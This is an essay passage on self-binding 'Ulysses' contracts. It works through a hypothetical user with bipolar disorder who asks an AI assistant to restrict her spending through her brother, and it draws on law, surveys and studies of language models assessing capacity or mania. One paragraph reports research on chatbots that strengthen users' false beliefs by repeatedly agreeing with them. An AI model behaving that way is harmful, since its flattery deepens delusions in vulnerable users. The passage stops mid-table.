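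In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz asked when people stick to their own plans. Someone who gives less weight to later events will keep to a plan only if each extra day of delay reduces that weight by the same proportion. Otherwise he may abandon the plan when the time comes, even if he has learned nothing new. Strotz, who began the article with the story of Ulysses, described two remedies. The first is precommitment, or removing the tempting option beforehand. The second is for people to make only plans that they will later carry out. For example, a drinker who knows he never stops at one glass would decline the first.

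Thomas Schelling, another economist, had written about precommitment in bargaining. A general, for example, can make his threat to stand and fight more credible by burning the bridges behind his army. Schelling later studied people who use such tactics on themselves. *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984) discusses a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthesia during the birth even if she demands it. It also describes a clinic in Denver where cocaine users could write a letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic would post if a random test showed they had used the drug again. A doctor might address his letter to the board that licensed him.

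Schelling noticed that the law does little to help people who want to bind themselves, because anyone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If Nadia promises herself not to spend her savings, she can release herself whenever she wants to spend them. She needs to make the promise to someone else, who can refuse to release her, and this is one of the better reasons for appointing a delegate.

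In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster defined binding oneself more strictly, as setting up a process in the outside world that makes a later choice more likely. Telling friends about a resolution to stop smoking qualifies, though only weakly, because a relapse would then be embarrassing, while keeping the resolution private does not. By this standard, a timer that the app's maker runs binds Nadia, but the message she typed in the spring hardly does, since a later message replaces it.

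Elster had also treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he partly withdrew this, because framers often want to bind other people, such as future majorities. Similarly, if Nadia shares her assistant with a partner, her clause restricts his purchases too, though he never agreed to it.

### A choice that looks different the day before

*Present bias* is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose Nadia is well and counts everything in the future at half its value. She is considering an act that would give her 6 units of benefit now and 10 units of harm a day later.

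| When she judges the act | Benefit | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | Half of 6 | Half of 10 | −2 |
| At the moment of choice | All of 6 | Half of 10 | +1 |
| Counting every day equally | All of 6 | All of 10 | −4 |

She wants somebody to stop her the day before, but wants to go ahead when the moment comes. She has learned nothing in between and has applied the same rule both times.

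If she binds herself, she is betting that the facts will be as she expects. If the cost turns out to be 3, the act would leave her 3 better off, counting every day equally, and the binding makes her forfeit that gain. Suppose the cost will be 10 with probability *p* and 3 otherwise. Binding saves her 4 in the first case and loses her 3 in the second, so it benefits her on average only if 4*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), which means that *p* must be above about 43%. Her earlier self would reach the same threshold, because she halves both figures. A binding that released her only when the cost was low would be better, but somebody would have to check the cost.

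The arithmetic does not show which self is right. The earlier Nadia discounts the future just as steeply as the later one, and looks more prudent only because she is far enough away to discount the benefit and the cost equally. Siding with her requires a further premise, for example that an event matters just as much however near it is. That premise is plausible for money but less obvious for Schelling's patient, who knows during labour how much it hurts and may not have known a month earlier.

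A delay can sometimes remove the need to choose between the two selves. If Nadia has to wait three days for the benefit as well as the cost, both are in the future. The act is then worth −2 even by the weights she uses at 3 a.m., so she would drop the request herself.

But this works only if her problem is impatience. Mania can last for weeks, and it changes what she believes as well as how long she is willing to wait. If she is sure on Monday that property prices are about to double, she may be just as sure on Thursday, when the clause expires and Tom is removed. In a long episode, the main use of the 72 hours is to give Tom and her doctor time to reach her. If she wants the lock to last as long as the illness, she has to tie it to her condition, which someone will then have to judge.

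### The argument for enforcement

The case for holding Nadia to her clause has five premises.

1. She had capacity when she wrote it, she understood it, and nobody pressed her to agree.
2. She foresaw the later refusal and said that it should not count.
3. Running one's own life includes being able to limit one's later choices, as people do when they take on a mortgage or sign up for the army.
4. Her later refusal comes from the condition she described, so it lacks the authority that her refusals usually have.
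5. Giving in to the refusal would probably do her serious harm, while the restriction is mild by comparison and will end.

If all five are true, someone who holds her to the clause respects her choices better than someone who gives in.

The second premise makes her case stronger than one based on precedent autonomy alone. Margo, in Dworkin's example, refused treatment in advance but did not say what should happen if she turned out to be happy. Nadia did anticipate her own objection, but she may object for a reason she didn't foresee. She wrote the clause with manic shopping in mind, and the flat in her childhood street may have come up for sale for the first time in twenty years.

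Thirteen years before she replied to Dworkin, Rebecca Dresser criticized the use of contracts for this purpose in *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists* (1982). The agreements she discussed would let a hospital hold a patient who did not meet the legal test for compulsory commitment. The third premise makes such agreements sound more ordinary than they are. Courts generally make a singer who breaks a contract pay damages rather than sing. A mortgage also has a lender who relies on the borrower's promise, whereas Nadia's clause is meant to benefit only her. If she no longer wants the benefit, it is harder to say whom she would be wronging.

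The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Self* (1986) that others may stop an adult from harming only himself if his choice is not voluntary enough to count as his own, and may stop him briefly to find out whether it is. On this view the sailors can ignore Ulysses because of what the song does to him, and his earlier order is evidence of that. Three days is a reasonable length for a pause to find out whether a choice is voluntary. If Nadia's clause kept Tom in place for three months, it could not be defended as a pause, and somebody would need evidence that she was ill.

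Jennifer Radden's *Second Thoughts* (1994) is about the freedom to revoke decisions about one's own future, which a Ulysses contract takes away. People value this freedom partly because second thoughts often come from better information. A clause is therefore easier to defend if it makes an exception for new information. Nadia could write that Tom may lift the limit at once if she shows him a surveyor's report and has slept the night before.

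### When the person still has capacity

Some people who want these contracts want them to take effect before they lose capacity. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a Dutch interview study, quotes a patient who said that doctors could not otherwise admit her, because she never becomes dangerous enough. In the first days of an episode, Nadia might understand what £40,000 is, what she would be giving up and why Tom would worry, and still say no to him. In that case, the simplest form of the fourth premise is false.

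John Davis defended enforcement even here, in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses Is Competent to Refuse* (2008). He argues that others respect a person's autonomy by letting her shape her circumstances as she wishes over the long period in which she will live with the consequences, rather than by giving her whatever she wants at this minute. His argument does not rely on the past wish having come first. Suppose Nadia wants to be free of the limit for three weeks but would regret its removal for the next ten years. Davis's reasoning favours keeping the limit, even though her refusal is competent.

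This argument seems to justify too much. If a competent man withdraws his consent to an operation, surgeons may not operate, even if he would probably have been glad of it for the rest of his life. Davis could reply that the man never asked anyone to hold him to his consent, whereas Nadia did. But that reply relies on her earlier instruction, when the argument was supposed to depend on her life from now on.

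Davis's approach also depends on predicting what the patient will think later, which is more reliable if she has been ill before. Even if she later approves, her approval may be hard to interpret. Someone who has been through compulsory treatment may come to accept it because she has to get on with the people who imposed it.

In practice, if capacity no longer protects Nadia, her protection depends entirely on how she worded the trigger. One of the Dutch patients had written that "a bit of excitement is still okay" and admitted that it was hard to tell when normal excitement became the start of mania. If Nadia's trigger were that vague, her excitement about a promotion at work might be enough to lock her out.

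Davis's argument seems good enough to justify a short wait before an assistant helps with a large purchase, since little is lost if the argument is wrong. It is a much weaker reason to inject a competent person with a drug she is refusing.

### The Dutch self-binding declaration

The Netherlands has had a legal form of Ulysses contract, the self-binding declaration, since 2008 and revised it in 2020. Unlike an English advance decision, it is for patients who want to be treated. A Dutch patient can also refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, but doctors can override that refusal if she meets the test for compulsory care, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*.

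Anyone aged 16 or over can make this kind of Ulysses contract while she has capacity, which an independent doctor or another approved expert must assess. She writes it with the clinician in charge of her care. It must state when she should receive compulsory care, which kinds, for how long at most, and when the care should stop. It also names the relatives or friends staff should contact. She, the clinician and the hospital's medical director all sign it. To withdraw it, she must repeat these steps, including the assessment, which stops her from cancelling it during an episode.

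Besides medication and admission, the law's list of compulsory care covers supervision, limits on visitors, and restrictions on how a person runs her life, including her use of communication devices. If Nadia lived in the Netherlands, she could therefore agree in advance that staff may take away her phone, and with it her access to the assistant.

Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, describe how a judge authorises compulsory care. The public prosecutor appoints a medical director, who arranges for an independent psychiatrist to examine the patient. A care manager drafts a treatment plan, the prosecutor petitions the court, and a civil judge decides. The judge must find a mental disorder, a resulting risk of harm, and no milder way to reduce that risk. Nauta and Meynen also report that a patient's objection must be respected unless she is incompetent,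 her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others. These conditions make it hard to enforce a declaration against someone who still has capacity and puts only her own savings at risk.

*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, found that authorisation based on a declaration can take over four weeks, by which time Nadia might have recovered or bought the flat. A nurse practitioner in the Dutch interviews recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that a patient needed care at once, but the authorisation still did not come within the three days he expected. Very few patients have made a declaration. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) warned that too many detailed rules would threaten the empowerment they were meant to bring.

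In May 2025 the Dutch government asked the country's supreme court, the Hoge Raad, for advice on a draft bill that would give declarations their own, faster procedure. A psychiatrist would report on whether the circumstances described in the declaration had arisen, a judge would rule within three working days of the petition, and staff could start the agreed care while waiting for the ruling. The Dutch interviewers' research group has proposed an even faster procedure, in which the patient's trusted person and psychiatrist apply together and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

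Under that proposal, a person like Tom would have some power to start the process but could not act alone. One patient's story suggests why he should have a part in it. Her sister rang the clinic to say that the patient was getting ill. Staff replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks the sister was clearly right. The sister had been there the last time the patient was ill and knew what to look for.

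The 21 people interviewed were mostly favourable, but the researchers had sought out patients who had a declaration and professionals who worked with them. Several described benefits that did not depend on force. An expert on the policy said that just having a declaration gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. Others described failures. One hospital learned only after a week that its patient had asked for medication immediately. Another patient had used his declaration to request a drug that doctors use against the side effects of antipsychotics. He did not get it and took this as further proof that psychiatrists could not be trusted. The maker of an AI assistant could cause the same disappointment by accepting terms that the assistant cannot carry out.

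### The American clause

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* is a model law that American states can adopt. It lets a person write a directive about mental health care alone and, if the state includes this option, add what the drafters call a Ulysses clause. The clause bars her from revoking all or part of the directive during a psychiatric or psychological event that she has specified. She can describe the event as broadly as "an acute mental health crisis" or as narrowly as one symptom combined with the refusal of one drug. A 2026 bill in the Hawaii Senate proposed to adopt the Act with this clause.

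The drafters required more formality for a Ulysses clause. A patient can give an ordinary health-care instruction aloud, and to appoint an agent she needs only one witness, who can watch by video. For a Ulysses clause, she needs two adult witnesses physically present with her. They must attest that, as far as they know, she understood the clause's risks and benefits and nobody coerced her. Neither the agent she appoints nor the agent's spouse or partner can be a witness.

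The clause does not specify who certifies that the event has begun. The Act is much more precise about capacity. A physician, a psychologist or, in some states, another trained professional must examine the patient at the time, and her relatives and her agent may not make the finding. If she objects, the finding has no effect until a second professional or a court confirms it, unless she needs prompt treatment to avoid imminent death or serious harm. So a brother could not certify Nadia's incapacity under the Act, although the separate American model law on financial powers would let her choose him to do so.

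Capacity matters because the clause only stops Nadia from cancelling the directive. The Act still preserves the right of anyone with capacity to make her own health-care decisions, whether or not she has a directive. The drafters explain that the clause keeps the directive in force so that others can carry it out if she is later found to lack capacity. A patient who still has capacity can apparently refuse the treatment while the directive remains in force, so the Act stops short of what Davis defends.

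| | Dutch declaration | American clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part in making it | The patient, her clinician, a medical director and an independent expert | The patient and two witnesses |
| Who decides that the trigger has occurred | A judge, with a psychiatrist's report | Nobody is named; professionals or a court decide on capacity |
| What others may do | Give the compulsory care she listed | Follow her directive on mental health care, despite an attempt to revoke it |
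| How long it lasts | Up to the maximum she set | Until the event ends; her agent's power stops if she regains capacity |

An agent can consent to her admission to a mental health facility only if she has expressly authorised this in writing. The Act also limits the length of the stay, but its text and official comment conflict. Under the text, the limit is the lower of the number of days in her directive and the number of days a guardian could commit her without the state's commitment procedure. Under the official comment, it is the higher of the two.

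The Act protects doctors from being sued if they follow a Ulysses clause in good faith. This probably matters a good deal, since a hospital's lawyers would otherwise advise it to believe a patient who says she has changed her mind. The makers of AI systems have no such protection, because the Act is about health care. It would not require a company to run Nadia's 72-hour clock, or protect the company from a lawsuit if she lost the flat.

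### What people with bipolar disorder think

The best evidence on whether people like Nadia want to be bound comes from a British survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for someone to state that she wanted her advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness", and then asked why. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*.

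Of 932 respondents who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, 77% thought a Ulysses contract was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against. The usually quoted figure of 82% in favour covers only the 565 who also gave a usable reason, and it is higher mainly because neutral respondents were much less likely to explain their answers. In the Dutch interview study, a smaller majority of 69% wanted such a clause in their own directive.

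Of those 565 people, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained there. Among those in favour, 89% gave as a reason that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite switch between two states, and several said they became a different person. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment sooner. One person who already gave staff permission to detain her when necessary said, "It gives back the power to me."

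Half of those against raised practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Forty percent said their thinking when ill is still valid, and the same proportion objected on grounds of rights or respect. One respondent enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state and did far more damage when depressed, but expected any psychiatrist to insist on treating both. Another had a very controlling family and feared being permanently bound by a plan. Only four people mentioned pressure from relatives, doctors or others, but it deserves more attention here because a user's delegate will often be a relative.

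The results probably overstate support. The charity emailed 20,134 people, and only 5.6% completed either this questionnaire or a parallel one for carers. Those who replied were mostly white, female and well educated, and people who had fallen out with services may not have been on its mailing list. The question also began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Still, even if true support were 50%, a ban on binding oneself would deny many patients something they want.

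The answers give less support to Davis. Most respondents, whichever side they took, seemed to assume that the directive would apply only once their ability to decide was impaired. Gergel and colleagues read this as evidence that patients expect a clear threshold, and as a reason to worry less about doctors stepping in too soon. That reading is generous, because people remember their worst episodes best, and the difficult decisions come in the first few days, when nobody is sure whether the threshold has been reached. And because the survey asked about care plans, it doesn't show how many respondents would let a brother control their spending through an app.

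### Savings, smoking and gambling

Answering yes in a survey doesn't bind anyone, but economists have also tested whether people will bind themselves in practice and whether it helps. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered randomly chosen customers of a Philippine bank an account from which they could not withdraw until they reached a date or a sum they had set themselves. The account paid no extra interest, and 28% accepted. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer than in the control group. In an emergency, the bank would release the money early only if the customer brought proof, such as a hospital bill. Nadia's clause needs this kind of exception for the case in which the cost turns out to be 3.

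People can also misjudge how large a penalty they need to keep a commitment. In Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020), savers in the Philippines set their own deposit schedule and their own penalty for missing it. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. John suggests that many chose penalties too small to change their behaviour, so they lost money without getting the benefit of the commitment.

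Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a deposit contract for smokers in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. Those who failed lost the money to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed up. But the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer helped only those who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

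An American trial shows how much people dislike putting their own money at risk. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), Scott Halpern and colleagues offered some smokers a reward for quitting and asked others to put down a $150 deposit as well. The reward programmes were accepted by 90% of the smokers offered them, and the deposit programmes by 14%. As a result, the rewards did better overall, with about 16% of smokers in the reward groups abstaining for six months, compared with 10% in the deposit groups. Among the minority who would have accepted either, the deposit seemed to work better. Self-binding clauses in AI assistants may likewise help the few who choose them and do little for everyone else.

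The everyday arrangement most like Nadia's clause is gambling self-exclusion, in which a gambler asks a casino or betting site to turn her away. Uptake is low here too. Robert Williams, Beverly West and Robert Simpson estimated in *Prevention of Problem Gambling* (2007) that between 0.6% and 7% of Canadian problem gamblers had signed up. In *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010), Sarah Nelson and colleagues followed up 113 people who had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos, which at that time meant for life. Most had cut down on gambling, but half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino succeeded, and the researchers attributed the improvement more to enrolling than to enforcement. The study had no comparison group, so participants may have cut down because they were already determined to stop when they enrolled.

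Britain's online scheme, Gamstop, has fewer gaps. One registration covers every gambling site with a British licence, and the gambler chooses a minimum period, from six months to five years, that she cannot shorten. After that period, the ban continues until she asks for its removal, and she then has to wait 24 hours. But the scheme doesn't cover unlicensed foreign sites, and some of them advertise this to people who have excluded themselves.

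Nadia would find a way round even more easily, because the clause she wrote in the spring binds only one assistant. She could open another chatbot or pay the £40,000 through her bank's own app. The clause would slow her down only if she were too attached to her usual assistant, or in too much of a hurry, to go elsewhere. If she turns out to be well and the seller is waiting, these workarounds would also let her buy the flat.

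## Decision-making capacity: when a present request loses its usual authority

A way around her terms matters less if Nadia has the capacity to make the decision herself. Most of the legal arrangements that her terms resemble, such as a welfare power of attorney, depend on capacity. An adult's request about her own affairs is normally followed, however foolish it seems to others. The usual legal reason for giving it less weight is a finding that she lacks capacity.

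### The four abilities

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do one or more of the following:

1. understand the information relevant to the decision
2. retain that information
3. use or weigh it in reaching the decision
4. communicate the decision by any means, including sign language.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding. A person understands it if she can follow an explanation that suits her, such as one in simple language or pictures. Remembering it for a short time can be enough. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* call this a "functional" test because it examines how she makes the decision.

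Failing the test does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity. SCIE's *Mental Capacity Act*, a guide from a British social care charity, sets out three questions that the UK Supreme Court supported in 2021. Can the person make this decision, with support if she needs it? If not, does she have an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain? And is that why she can't decide? If Nadia cannot weigh up the flat because the seller has not told her how long the lease runs, her illness is not the cause, and she needs to see the lease.

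The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* starts by assuming that Nadia has capacity. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her, or merely because her decision is unwise. The Act's official notes suggest a comfortable setting, or an expert who can help the person express their views. For Nadia, a practicable step might be to ask the seller for two more days so that she can decide after some sleep.

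Anyone who claims in court that Nadia lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not, under a provision that the charity Legal Action Group reproduces. Suppose again that she is manic for four weeks a year and unable to decide about large purchases throughout those weeks. On a random night, the odds are 12 to 1 that she can decide. To show that she probably can't, the evidence has to be more than 12 times as likely during an episode as when she is well. A request for £40,000 at 3 a.m. might meet that standard, but a cheerful mood would not.

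A finding about capacity covers one decision at one time. Coventry City Council's guide to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* notes that someone may lack capacity for some decisions but not others, and that the loss can be temporary. Different decisions require different information, some of it harder to weigh. A general finding that "Nadia lacks capacity" would take away choices she can still make, and a finding made on Monday might be wrong by Thursday.

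### Nadia's three requests

Nadia asks for £40,000 and for Tom's removal. Removing him would end his power over her spending and stop the warnings he receives, so she is making three requests. Suppose she is a few days into an episode and convinced that property prices will double by summer.

She can state the price of the flat, remember it and say clearly that she wants to pay. But when someone asks what she would do if prices fell, she replies that they can't. Losing her savings is a foreseeable consequence, and if mania prevents her from treating it as possible, she cannot weigh it. An ordinary optimist might make the same purchase and pass the test, because he could consider that he might be wrong and still choose the risk.

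To end Tom's power over her spending, she needs to consider why she gave it to him and what might happen in another episode. If she insists that she is cured and will never be ill again, she probably can't weigh this decision either. If she instead says that Tom was abroad last time and that a friend who lives nearby would do the job better, she has a sensible reason and may be able to weigh the change even tonight.

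Stopping the warnings may be the easiest of the three to decide. Perhaps Tom passed the last warning on to their parents, and Nadia would rather risk a longer episode than have him do it again. She understands the risk and has a reason that does not depend on house prices. She probably has capacity for this decision even if she is manic.

An assistant that followed these findings would stop informing Tom but keep his spending limit. This is awkward, because Tom would then be setting limits without knowing how she was, but it is more accurate than judging the whole message at once. If she repeated all three requests at noon after a night's sleep, the findings might change.

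### Whether a riskier choice demands more capacity

In *Deciding for Others*, Buchanan and Brock argue that the standard of capacity should rise with the risk. An assessor can mistakenly overrule someone who was able to decide, or let someone come to harm through a choice he was not able to make. The second mistake becomes worse as the possible harm increases, so Buchanan and Brock would demand better understanding and reasoning before accepting a dangerous choice. The English judge Lord Donaldson took a similar view in *Re T* (1992), a case about a woman who refused a blood transfusion.

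This view implies that a patient can have capacity to accept an operation but not to refuse it. Mark Wicclair objected to that asymmetry in *Patient Decision-Making Capacity and Risk* (1991). To choose between two options, the patient has to understand both, so it is hard to see why her ability should depend on which one she picks. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert also objected, arguing in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990) that a competent person can make a seriously irrational decision, and that doctors who want to overrule her because of the harm should defend that openly instead of calling her incompetent.

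Ian Wilks defended the risk-related standard in *The Debate over Risk-Related Standards of Competence* (1997) with the example of a tightrope walker. We might call someone competent to cross with a safety net but not without one, although the rope is the same. The example is persuasive, but it can also support the more modest view that the walker's skill is unchanged and we may only want to be surer of it when a fall would kill him. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, likewise think that risk should affect how much evidence of capacity we require but not how much capacity a person needs.

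The more modest view, in which an assistant applies one standard and checks more carefully when more is at stake, is better for Nadia. Under a sliding scale, she could have capacity to lower her spending limit but not to raise it, and to keep Tom but not to remove him. The test would then come close to measuring whether she agrees with her brother. With one standard, the assistant can accept a quick answer about a pudding, but for a decision about £40,000 it should ask what she would do if prices fell, and a clinician should hear the answer.

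The English Act does not set a stricter test of capacity for riskier decisions. But a risky decision usually has more consequences to weigh, so the test is often harder to pass.

### The challenge from the UN disability convention

Buchanan, Brock and their critics all assume that someone who fails a fair test may lose control of a decision. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) casts doubt on that assumption. It guarantees disabled people the same *legal capacity* as others, meaning the power to hold rights and exercise them, for example by signing a contract. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee of experts that monitors the treaty concluded that under this article a state may not take away someone's legal capacity because of her limited mental capacity.

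The committee rejects the functional test because, in practice, officials apply it to disabled people, and because it presumes that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone else's mind. The committee tells states to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person, with support. If nobody can establish what the person wants after a serious effort, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not the person's best interests.

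On this view, Nadia's 3 a.m. request would not lose its authority because she was manic. But the General Comment treats planning ahead as a form of support. It says the person should decide when her advance directive takes effect, and that this should not depend on an assessment of her mental capacity. Nadia could therefore write her own trigger. The General Comment also requires that she be free to end or change a support relationship at any time, which seems to rule out making her wait 72 hours to remove Tom.

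Critics reply that the committee's position would harm the people it is meant to protect. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argue in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* (2015) that it threatens other rights of people with mental illness, including their rights to health, liberty and life. Somebody also has to decide for an unconscious patient, and following the best interpretation of her wishes looks much like substituted judgment, though the committee calls it support. The committee's comments do not bind governments, and Canada and Australia joined the treaty with declarations that preserve some substitute decision-making.

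In 2019, the psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed a way to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing a person's *will*, meaning her deeply held and fairly stable commitments, from her *preferences*, meaning what she wants at the moment. When the two conflict, Szmukler gives priority to her will. That seems to favour the terms Nadia wrote in the spring, but she has also wanted to live in her childhood street for years, so that wish may be part of her will too.

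The charge of discrimination is harder to answer. The second of the three English questions is whether the person has an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Under the Act, a healthy woman too infatuated with a swindler to weigh the risk keeps control of her money, while Nadia may lose control of hers for equally poor reasoning. One reply is that mania passes, so others can hand control back in a few weeks. That justifies a short restriction but does not explain why only ill people should face it.

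### A delegate who supports but does not override

The alternative is *supported decision-making*, in which other people help someone make and express her own decision. In Sweden, for example, a personal ombudsman works for a person with serious mental illness and does only what she asks. A user could appoint a delegate on the same terms. Tom would then have a right to be told what was happening and would be invited to join the conversation, but he would have no authority to instruct the AI.

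On the night of the £40,000 deposit, the assistant would tell Nadia how much the payment would leave in her account and whether she could get it back. It would offer to ring Tom and to draft a note asking the seller to wait until Friday. Once Tom was awake, he could ask how she would pay the mortgage if she lost her job, remind her what happened last time, and help her explain why the street means so much to her. If Nadia sent several half-finished plans at once, he could tell the assistant which one he thought she meant, and she could correct him. If she still wanted the flat, the assistant would help her buy it even if Tom disagreed.

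This arrangement fits OpenAI's chain of command without any special developer message, because Tom's words never outrank Nadia's. It would also have suited the man with mild cognitive impairment who needed a relative's face to change a reminder. Support is most useful to someone who feels confused or overwhelmed, but Nadia expects to feel neither. She wrote her terms because she expects to listen to Tom and then go ahead anyway.

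### Whether a chatbot can judge capacity from text

A chatbot could ask the questions in the four-part test, since an assessment is largely a conversation. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik et al., 2026) tested whether language models can also reach the right conclusion. The study used the files of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred to a board of three medical specialists. Forensic doctors turned each file into an anonymous summary of the diagnosis, test scores and examination findings. Three models read each summary and the relevant law, then chose one of four legal measures or no guardianship.

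The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases. Always choosing full guardianship would have matched the board in 65.8%. The models did worst on the 27 people for whom the board recommended a kind of guardianship that the person must request. They agreed with the board on about 30% of these and usually chose full guardianship instead. The summaries did not mention whether the person had made a request, which may explain part of the error. When the researchers repeated the test a month later, the models gave the same answer at least 94% of the time, so asking a model twice would catch few of its mistakes.

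Aydogan and colleagues gave the models facts that doctors had already gathered, but a chatbot would have to gather them itself. In addition, the board was judging people's general legal status, and only about three of those people had bipolar disorder. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model could tell that Nadia can decide about Tom's warnings but not about the flat.

Other researchers have tested whether models can recognise mental illness, which is related to incapacity but does not prove it. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski et al., 2026) tested 11 models on transcripts of the first half hour of interviews about early psychotic symptoms. The most accurate model detected 93% of the cases that met the criteria for high risk but also flagged 42% of those that did not. In eight of the 15 worst errors, a model had mistaken an unusual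 but normal experience, such as mistrust after being badly treated, for a symptom. If a detector for mania had the same error rates, a flag would raise the chance that Nadia was manic from 8% to only about 16%.

Models did better on mania in a study by Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*. A trained performer acted out one interview each for mania, depression and schizophrenia. Ten models read the transcripts, while 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers, watched the videos. On the mania interview, GPT-5.1 rated 76% of the 100 possible symptoms correctly, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An assessor has to see the patient to rate nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness.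 Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 marked 63% of its ratings for these as impossible to assess. This caution was appropriate, but a friend in the room could have observed these symptoms directly.

A voice carries more information than text, but it may still not reveal what Nadia's assistant needs to know. Yamaguchi, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States*, analysed recordings of 61 Japanese patients with bipolar disorder and 99 healthy volunteers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their classifier scored 0.916 at telling patients from volunteers, but only 0.601 at telling patients with manic or mixed symptoms from patients who were well, a result that chance could explain. Nearly all the useful signals were in the sound of the voice rather than the words.

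Nadia has already told her assistant that she has bipolar disorder, so it needs to make the second distinction. That comparison involved only 36 people and did not follow them over time. A system that could compare Nadia's voice with how she usually sounds might do better. The review *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* describes one study that analysed people's routine phone calls for an average of 208 days and found links between their voices and manic states, though the links differed between men and women.

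Very good test scores can fall sharply on new material. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter for mental health crises made by Verily, which employs most of them. On 1,800 simulated messages, the filter caught 99.0% of crises and correctly passed 99.2% of other messages. If 2% of messages were real crises, about 72% of the messages it flagged would be real crises. On a second dataset, it correctly passed only 85.9% of harmless messages, and at the same 2% rate, only about 12% of the messages it flagged would be real crises. About nine in ten of the simulated crisis messages stated the danger outright, which Nadia's message does not.

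The models in these studies are at least about a year old, and newer ones would probably reason better about the same transcripts. But they would still depend on what Nadia chose to type, and a chat about mortgages is unlikely to mention sleep. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* found that models usually scored symptoms better from partly scripted interviews than from open conversation, because the interviewers had asked about the symptoms.

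The assistant may also have been a biased observer. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe how chatbots can strengthen a false belief by repeatedly agreeing with it. If an assistant has praised Nadia's property plans for three weeks, she may reasonably ask why it doubts her tonight. It could be more useful as a note-taker, asking what she would do if prices fell, recording her answer word for word and, if she had given permission earlier, passing it to a clinician who has met her.

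### What relatives notice

People close to the user may notice problems that she does not see and the software does not detect. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental health harm that people linked to chatbots. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The person affected wrote 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners, friends or others wrote the other 90. Clinicians coded each account and found clear descriptions of delusions in 102.

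Loss of insight, meaning that the person did not recognise that something was wrong, appeared in 22% of the first-hand accounts and 60% of the second-hand ones. An outside observer may be better able to notice it, because someone who has lost insight is badly placed to report it, while her brother can see that she has stopped sleeping and laughs at the suggestion that she is ill. Isolation was also more common in the second-hand accounts, at 84% compared with 31%.

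However, the two groups described different people, so the figures do not show that relatives noticed what the users missed. A person usually needs some insight to report that a chatbot harmed her, which would lower the figure for users. Relatives may contact a support group mainly about severe or obvious cases, which would raise the figure for relatives. The survey also asked the two groups different questions, and the clinicians could code only what people happened to mention. The clinicians agreed only moderately on which accounts described a loss of insight.

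More importantly for a delegate, everyone in the survey was reporting harm. A brother who had panicked over a sound business plan had no reason to respond, so the survey cannot show how often relatives are wrong. Nadia would want to know that before letting Tom's opinion count against hers. A better study would ask both the patient and the relative about the same weeks, including weeks when the relative worried for nothing. Someone can also lose insight into an illness without losing capacity. Nadia could deny being manic and still have a good reason to stop the warnings.

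### Four possible triggers

Nadia's terms could take effect when a clinician finds that she lacks capacity, when Tom says she does, when two people agree that she does, or when signs she named in advance appear. No available method is both quick and accurate, so she has to choose which mistakes she would rather risk.

| Trigger | How soon it could work at 3 a.m. | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
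| A clinician's finding | In hours or days | It comes after the money has gone |
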